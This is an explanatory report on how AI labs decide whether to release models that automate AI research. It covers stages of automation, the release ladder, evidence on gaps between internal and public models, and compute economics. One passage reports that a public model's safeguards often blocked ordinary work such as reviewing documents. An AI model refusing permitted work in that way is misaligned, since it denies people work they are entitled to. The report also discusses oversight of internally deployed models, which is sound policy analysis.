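# What determines whether AI models that automate research are released to the public

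## Kinds of release and kinds of research automation

A research-automating model is an AI model that does a meaningful share of the work of developing better AI, from running experiments to carrying out whole research projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading AI companies ("labs"), all use AI this way. Their staff often use a new model before customers can buy it, and a lab may decide never to sell it. Whether the public gets such a model depends on what the lab stands to gain, the rules it has published for itself and, especially since 2026, governments.

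AI research involves more than programming. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) define AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Their report grew out of a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, with people from the labs, government, academia and civil society. They rank the tasks by how hard they appear to automate. Software and hardware engineering is the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas. The hardest is strategy, which means deciding which directions deserve people and computing power.

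### How much of the research a model does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from a model that only suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that run the whole research process. Three stages are enough for judging release: assistance, delegation and the full research cycle.

Under assistance, a person does the research and the model helps them work faster. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff working this way with early chatbots from 2023, copying short pieces of generated code into their text editors. The gain at this stage is easy to overrate. Toner and colleagues point to a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

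In delegation, a researcher gives the model a bounded job and the model does it alone. Anthropic tests this by giving each new model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster without changing the result. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The 52x figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figure itself.

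In the full cycle, the model picks a question, proposes hypotheses, tests them, reads the results and decides what to try next. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026, when it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

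In late 2026 the leading labs are well into delegation and are trying out parts of the full cycle. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, while people still chose the goals.

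Humans' last advantage, choosing the next step in research, is shrinking, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models to suggest a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

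None of this shows how fast the whole enterprise is moving, which a rival or regulator would most like to know. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The doubling is a central guess. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

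### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each generation of AI models improves the next. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described the extreme case in 1964, in which a machine smarter than people would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

People now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in his lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which covers the interview, uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug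 their successors. By that looser standard, every leading lab is already doing it. A headline about recursive self-improvement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work humans still do.

Whether the loop leads to an explosion is a separate dispute. Some participants in the CSET workshop expected each round of automation to speed up the next, until people drop out of the process. Others expected bottlenecks, and their usual argument is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole goes faster by

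$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster, the total speedup is about 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time, the total speedup could not exceed 5, because people would still do the other 20% at the old pace. Those who expect faster progress reply that the share of work done by people will shrink. Toner and colleagues doubted that evidence could settle the matter in advance, since each side can explain away the other's data.

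Forecasts differ accordingly. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's essay, which outsiders received with some suspicion. *RSI Is the New AGI* includes the reaction of Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in the essay, along with a lot of sincere belief.

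The dispute matters for release because a few months of exclusive use are worth a great deal to a lab if gains compound, whereas the lab loses little by selling access if gains stall.

### The release ladder

"Release" covers several arrangements, and they differ in who can use the model and in whether anyone can take it back.

| Rung | Who can use the model | Who controls access | Can the lab reverse it? |
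|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The lab's staff and its own AI agents | The lab | Yes, unless someone steals the model |
| Named partners | Organisations that the lab picks | The lab, by contract | Yes, by ending access |
| Vetted users | Applicants who pass the lab's checks | The lab, through its vetting rules | Yes, user by user |
| Public with safeguards | Almost anyone | The lab, through terms of service, training and filters | Access yes; what users have already made or learned, no |
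| Public without safeguards | Almost anyone, for almost anything | The lab, which keeps only the off switch | As above, with more misuse in the meantime |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody, once people have downloaded it | No |

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment, the lowest level of release, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Limited release covers named partners and vetted users, and every level above those is public release. Safeguards for public release include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The same model can be released at two levels at once, as Anthropic has done with Mythos (for vetted users) and Fable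 (for the public, with stronger safeguards).

Public models without safeguards are rarer than one might expect from the ladder. Labs build and do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues note that the public cannot access these models.

At every level of release except open weights, the model runs on computers that the lab owns or rents, so the lab can cut off access, and a government can force it to. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. By the time a lab cuts off access, a competitor may have collected enough of the model's answers to train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. A lab cannot cut off access to open weights that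 people have already downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards with some further training.

### Two early precedents

OpenAI used a staged release for GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019. In February it described the model but published only a small version, because it feared uses such as automated disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), in November. By then two researchers from Brown University had posted their own reconstruction of the full version. The staged release gave people nine months to study the smaller versions and look for misuse, but it did not give OpenAI control over the capability, since others could reproduce the model for a modest sum.

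GPT-4 stayed internal for longer. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had it for about six months before releasing it publicly in March 2023. They also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

Those months gave OpenAI little automated research, because GPT-4 could handle only tasks that take a person about four minutes, on the METR measure that Clark cites. The same delay would matter more today. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, up from every seven. If it doubles every $d$ months, a lab that stays on the trend and holds a model for $h$ months will, by the time it releases that model, have another in-house that handles tasks $2^{h/d}$ times as long. For a six-month delay, that factor is 1.8 at the former rate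 and 2.8 at the current one.

### Why the choice matters

A lab that doesn't release a research-automating model keeps the benefits for itself. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, at which point income from selling access might look small next to the value of the work done inside. Competitors would get no help from the model, and the leader would pull further ahead. Release spreads the gains to customers and to scientists in other fields, but it also makes the model available to rivals and attackers. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of work for defenders, and criminals would value the same skill. People who want strong models held back often want to give defenders a head start in cases like this.

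Release also affects who can examine the model. Once a model is public, thousands of people test it, with or without the lab's approval. Stix and colleagues worry that an internal model may get less testing and weaker safeguards while having more access, for instance to the lab's code, its computing clusters and the training of its own successor. They concede that much of this is speculation, because in 2025 almost nothing was public about how labs used their models internally. METR's work at Anthropic has since shown that outsiders can investigate without a release, but the lab decides how much they may disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation was that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

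Release also affects who can see progress coming. The scenario that most worried participants at the CSET workshop was a large, secret acceleration inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it. Something similar already shows in the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models rule out that interpretation. Toner and colleagues would therefore like companies to disclose, among other things, the gap between their internal and public models. Even in public models, abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to the title of a November 2026 update by METR staff (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,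 2026).

### The questions to ask about a model

A forecast must first specify the level of access, because a developer may release a model to vetted users without releasing its weights openly. The forecast then depends on three questions.

Whether a model is released depends partly on whether the lab wants to release it. OpenAI writes that people at the company still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Those people weigh income and reputation against the value of keeping the model for themselves. Some labs have decided in advance. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has said it will have one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues take this to mean that the company will probably keep everything it builds before then internal.

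Whether a model is released depends partly on the lab's own rules. Each leading lab has published a safety framework that ties extra precautions to particular levels of ability. People can disagree about whether a model has reached such a level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

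Whether a government allows a release depends partly on how laws define their terms. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, so some rules may apply to a model before any customer sees it. Governments can also intervene after launch. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic when its models were already in use.

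## How far public models lag behind internal ones

A lab's own staff can usually do more with its models than outsiders can. This access gap exists even at a lab that plans to sell everything it builds, because employees get each new model first. A lab with a wider gap gives up more of its advantage over outsiders when it releases its models.

One can measure the gap in time (how long outsiders wait for a model), in benchmark scores, or in uplift, which is how many times faster people work with a model than without it. The choice of unit matters because a two-month wait leaves outsiders much further behind when models are improving quickly than when they are improving slowly.

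### Five sources of the gap

*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists five sources of the gap, starting with the one its author expected to matter most. The author had outside safety researchers and auditors in mind, but the list applies to any outsider.

A lab may never sell its best model, or may share it only with a few partners such as the military. According to the post, the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price in late June 2026. The author expected models at the level of Mythos to go on sale within weeks, but gave perhaps a 10% chance that they would be the last generation almost anyone could buy. The author also thought it more likely than not that labs would not sell superhuman AI researchers to the general public until they had built superintelligence.

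A lab may also delay a model's release and use it internally first. Before Mythos, such delays hardly hurt outsiders, because successive models were so similar that using the older one for a few weeks made little difference. The author expected public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, mostly because governments would take part in release decisions and stronger models need more vetting.

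Safeguards widen the gap when they apply to customers but not to staff. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes AI research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed". The LessWrong author did not expect safeguards to hold outsiders back much, but several researchers who replied to the post disagreed. One, a strategy researcher at Forethought, had used Fable for about five days and found that it reasonably often blocked ordinary work, such as reviewing documents. Another wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for research on keeping AI models under control.

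Cost and rate limits would leave a gap even if everyone got the same model on the same day. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is loose, but even a tenth of it would be a large advantage. The LessWrong author was not very worried about cost, because philanthropists could pay for outside safety work if labs sold access without a markup, but most outsiders have no such backer.

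The last source of the gap is that lab staff can freely fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular kind of task, while customers often cannot. The author doubted that this matters much for getting work done, since a model tuned for a lab's own research should handle similar research elsewhere. A commenter replied that people who study AI models need fine-tuning and a view of the model's internals much more than people who use models to work faster do.

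The gap in benchmark scores between internal and public models reflects models being withheld or released late. It mostly leaves out the effects of safeguards, cost and fine-tuning, so it will tend to understate the gap between what internal and public users can do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on internal models comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used for training), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. The team neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased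 models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

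The interval understates the overall uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. But Mowshowitz notes that adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

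METR called its 80% figure for AI's share of the current acceleration a substantially uncertain guess, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is less at odds with a doubling of overall progress than it looks, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The argument runs as follows:

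1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. To reach four while compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from two to three.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and progress follows the square root of their product, then a threefold gain with no extra computing power takes $3^2 = 9$ times the labour. A twofold gain takes 4 times.
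3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes more labour still. Cotra ends up at roughly 10 times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and agreement between a rough model and an emoji poll on Slack is not strong confirmation. The figure of 10 or 12 is still more useful than the doubling for estimating the access gap, because it concerns what people get out of the best internal model. Calculating the gap would also require the same people's uplift from the best public model.

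Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration were also left out. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

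METR disclosed that, midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. It also disclosed that one METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It did criticise Anthropic in places. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that the company's public risk report of August understated the acceleration.

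### From index points to months

METR's chart of AECI scores includes several unreleased models alongside the public ones, so outsiders can estimate the gap. Brinton's November 2026 post *If it's not safe for the public* argues that labs should do research only with models they have released. It compares internal and public models day by day from late February to late September and finds that the internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average. The average rises to 5.4 after allowing for the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5, and falls to 4.5 on another count.

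To convert points into time, one divides by the rate at which scores are rising. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's notes on the same chart, puts the trend at 29 points a year:

$$\frac{5 \text{ points}}{29 \text{ points per year}} \approx 0.17 \text{ years} \approx 2 \text{ months}.$$

Brinton's other two figures give 1.9 and 2.2 months. The answer depends much more on the growth rate. Before the acceleration, scores rose by about $29/1.9 \approx 15$ points a year, and at that pace the same 5 points would take almost four months. A constant gap in points therefore shrinks in months as progress speeds up, which can make it look as if the lab were sharing its models sooner.

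dprkay reads the chart differently. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and they are only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model. Both readings can be right. The gap should be narrowest on the day a public model comes out and widen again once staff move on to the next one, and Brinton averaged over the whole cycle. Someone asking what outsiders typically lack should use the average. The launch-day figure is better for asking how much a lab holds back even when it does release.

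Either figure could be too low. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, but a small team may have had it for some time by then. One commenter on the LessWrong access post thought that labs might restrict their best models to fewer and fewer staff, which would make that date a less accurate marker of when internal use begins. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, as Bot Mutiny notes, and once models get nearly everything right, a better model can score only slightly higher.

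Index points may also not translate into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that index scores imply a model can handle with the length OpenAI and Google measured internally. At an 80% success rate, the implied length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These results are a reason not to read much into a 5-point lead. They don't show that the gap is small, though, because a slightly better model may no longer need constant help with real work.

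### What a fixed delay costs

Even if labs always waited the same number of months before releasing, outsiders could fall further behind. Let $\text{uplift}(T)$ be the uplift from the best internal model at time $T$, and let $\delta$ be the delay. Insiders then work faster than outsiders by a factor of

$$\frac{\text{uplift}(T)}{\text{uplift}(T-\delta)}.$$

If uplift doubles every six months and public models lag internal ones by three months, insiders always have $2^{3/6}$, or about 1.4, times as much uplift as outsiders. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, as one would expect when each model speeds up work on the next, this factor grows even if the delay stays the same.

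*Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures for uplift in software research from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Dividing the insiders' uplift by the outsiders' shows how much each delay disadvantages outsiders.

| Date in the forecast | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift, 3 months behind | Cost of 3 months | Outsiders' uplift, 6 months behind | Cost of 6 months |
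|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | 1.4 | about 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 190 |

In May 2029, an outsider who is three months behind has February's best model. It gives an uplift of 84, more than insiders had at any time before February, but insiders now work about 20 times faster than the outsider. In February, the same three-month delay meant that insiders worked about 9 times faster. The post's author concludes that equal access might help outside safety groups more than ten times as many staff would.

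The table's dates are already outdated. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Cotra also estimates that algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as they used to, which is close to the 2.8 that the table gives for June 2028, though the two measures may not match exactly. Earlier dates alone do not change how much is lost through a delay, which depends on how steeply uplift rises.

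That steepness is the weak point, because an uplift of 1,700 assumes that nothing slows the loop down. The earlier example of Amdahl's law caps uplift at 5, so even a very long delay could leave outsiders at most five times slower. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but the supporting details are redacted. The post's author also expected the table to overstate the gap for safety groups, because AI helps much of their work less than it helps software research.

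### Evidence from mathematics

The public sometimes sees a model's work before it can use the model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz wrote that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

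In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, guiding the approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people outside Anthropic could confirm it without access to whatever Alpöge had used to find it.

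Results like these are hard to dismiss as benchmark tuning, but they are a poor measure of the gap. A lab picks which results to publish and when, and a lab that publishes nothing may have an equally strong model. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for a choice of research direction. And when a lab employee produces a proof with a model, it is unclear how much of the result is due to the model rather than the computing budget or the mathematician. A cleaner test would be to run the best model on public sale that day on OpenAI's 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and budget, and count how many of the 372 it also solved.

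## What a lab gains and loses by releasing its best model

Even without safety rules or government demands, a lab would have commercial reasons both to keep a research-automating model for its own staff and to sell it. Many of these reasons involve computing power, which customers and researchers both want and someone has to pay for.

### Computing power and staff time

Chips that are running a model for customers can't run the lab's experiments at the same time, and a lab cannot always buy more. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that "the market for compute is intensely competitive". Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explains that all three also need chips for their own AI products and could put those products first.

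Customers notice the shortage. *AI 162: Visions of Mythos* quotes an Anthropic employee announcing that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowance faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time, when demand peaks. Subscribers' usage is an obvious thing to cut, because they pay little for heavy use. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, compares a 36-hour research run inside a lab with what a customer can do in the same time. The lab's run uses 31 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would cost about $1,250 at the top list prices. A subscriber who makes full use of a $200-a-month plan gets about 3 million tokens in that time, worth about $125, which would add up to about $2,500 over a month.

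Research already seems to take most of Anthropic's computing power. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. The fund also estimates that Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026.

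These are an investor's estimates, but published accounts allow a rough check. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter and took in $11.6 billion. If 30% of that computing served customers, it cost about $1.7 billion, for a margin of about 85%. 吕 (2026), in *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, puts the margin on running models for customers at 70% to 85%, up from 38% a year earlier. The letter's 30% figure therefore fits only the top of that range, unless the research share rose sharply after June, which the jump in internal usage makes plausible.

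Release also takes up staff time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists the work in a December 2026 essay, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. The lab has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for jobs that its own researchers don't need done, such as designing slides. The safety part of this work may be growing fastest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two labs no longer think their most capable models can be released safely.

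### What rivals gain from a release

A rival's researchers can buy access to a released model and use it to speed up their own work. They can also distil it and so get part of the benefit of the original training without having to work out how the first lab did it.

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing products. The accusation alone doesn't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying.

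Even a release that helped rivals only modestly would significantly weaken a lab's position, because leads are short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a lab is three months ahead and a release helps its nearest rival catch up by six weeks, the lab loses half its lead.

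Competitors can still distill the models a lab already sells, so withholding its best model protects only the abilities that those older models lack. A lab therefore has little to protect unless it expects its next model to be much better at research.

### What a lab earns by releasing

The most obvious gain is revenue, which was very large by late 2026. Anthropic's figures below come from its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's come from press reports in The Information (*OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), GameBusiness.jp (*OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引*, 2026) and EconoTimes (*OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

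| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion | about $10.9 billion |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

One strong month raises Anthropic's annualised revenue figure a good deal, because the company multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a year's worth of subscriptions. Ehsan notes that multiplying the whole quarter's revenue by four gives about $68 billion.

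Better models seem to bring in more of this money. The Information attributes OpenAI's rebound after a slower period partly to demand for its newer models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the spring to 47%, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links to a period when customers found its models worse than competitors'. Mowshowitz also mentions seasonal effects and customers' objections to Anthropic's data retention, so model quality was probably not the only cause.

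Business customers can leave quickly. According to 吕, 75% to 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies that call its models from their own software and pay by use. Ehsan warns that such revenue can fall as fast as it rose. More than 11,900 customers now pay Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. This spreads the risk, but it also means more large customers have a reason to compare models.

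Anthropic also has to pay for computing and infrastructure. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion in future commitments, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Forlini points out that these costs could outgrow the company's ability to pay. OpenAI, which loses more than a dollar for each dollar it takes in, depends even more on investors' confidence.

A lab also learns about its model by releasing it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that wide use helps a lab find out what a model can do, and that a selected group of outside researchers and businesses would provide only some of that benefit. This also matters commercially, because customers try the model on work that the lab's staff never do. It matters less if the lab mainly wants a model that is better at AI research, because its own researchers are then the users whose experience counts most.

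### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a lab rents 100 units of computing power for a year at $1 million each. It owes this rent however it uses them. A unit that serves customers brings in $4 million, a margin of 75%.

A unit that goes to research brings in future profit instead. The lab runs its most promising experiments first, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If $R$ units go to research, let the last of them be worth, in millions of dollars,

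$$4m\sqrt{\frac{50}{R}},$$

where $m$ is how productive computing power is in research compared with today. The lab breaks even when this last unit is worth as much as a unit sold, so

$$4m\sqrt{\frac{50}{R}} = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = 50m^2.$$

Today the lab splits its computing power equally between its own research and its customers. If a better model makes research 20% more productive, the lab keeps 72% of that power for research. Once the gain passes about 41%, it keeps everything and serves no customers.

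But revenue can also buy next year's chips. Let $k$ be what a dollar of revenue is worth to the lab. If investors will lend or give it all the money it can use, $k$ is 1. If each dollar of revenue pays for chips that it couldn't otherwise afford, and those chips bring back $1.50, $k$ is 1.5. A unit sold is now worth $4k$ million, and the break-even point moves back to

$$R = 50\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^2.$$

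At $m = 1.2$ and $k = 1.5$, the lab keeps only 32 units for research instead of 72.

The analysis so far applies to whichever model the lab sells. Now suppose it sells an older model, and customers would pay 25% more per unit of computing for its best one. The table shows how the lab splits its computing power between sales and research while selling the older model, and how much it would gain across both by selling its best model and choosing a new split.

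| Research productivity ($m$) | Units kept for research, $k=1$ | Gain from release, $k=1$ | Units kept for research, $k=1.5$ | Gain from release, $k=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | $60 million | 22 | $123 million |
| 1.2 | 72 | $42 million | 32 | $112 million |
| 1.4 | 98 | $22 million | 44 | $98 million |
| 2.0 | 100 | 0 | 89 | $43 million |

The lab has to weigh this gain against the cost of release in staff time and lost lead, say $30 million. If it has all the money it needs, it stops releasing its best model when $m$ reaches about 1.3. At that point it still uses about 12 units to sell the older model, so customers could still buy a product, but it would have stopped improving. If the lab needs revenue to buy chips, it keeps releasing its best model until $m$ reaches about 2.1.

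The most doubtful assumption is that a model that is better at research is worth no more to customers. If the new model made research 20% more productive and also earned 20% more per unit sold, the two changes would cancel and leave the split unchanged. Rising margins also favor selling. At last year's margin of 38%, a unit sold would have brought in only $1.6 million.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

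Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, raising up to about $64 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand. A lab with that much cash needs this quarter's revenue less, so its $k$ in the example would be closer to 1. But the two sums together would cover only about a third of the commitments Forlini counts.

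Anthropic's new shareholders can do little to force it to release a model. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to stockholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. A falling share price would still hurt the company by making later fundraising more expensive and employees' shares worth less.

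Less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The listing evidently did not rule out a costly delay. But this delay is weak evidence of what the company would do with a finished model, because this one was not yet ready to sell.

Anthropic's investors might even approve of withholding its best model. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who bought shares on that basis could accept lower sales for a while in exchange for faster research. OpenAI's investors will face the same trade-off if the company goes public next year, as Parekh (2026) expects in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*.

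### Patel's prediction

Patel argues that a leading lab that follows its incentives will let the gap between its internal and public models widen. Even a fixed delay leaves the public further behind as progress speeds up. Patel also expects the delay to grow, because the work of releasing a model slows research just when research is most valuable.

Public anger could also discourage release. Patel thinks AI may be only a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish, though there is no sign of it in the data yet. If every new model then threatened another group of workers, a lab might fear that a release would provoke the government, whereas private research would attract less attention. Meanwhile, the benefits of release shrink, because a lab expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more access now. Patel calls the labs recursive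 self-improvement companies "that happen to be serving users on the way". Patel proposes barring labs from using a model to build a successor until that model has been public for 90 days.

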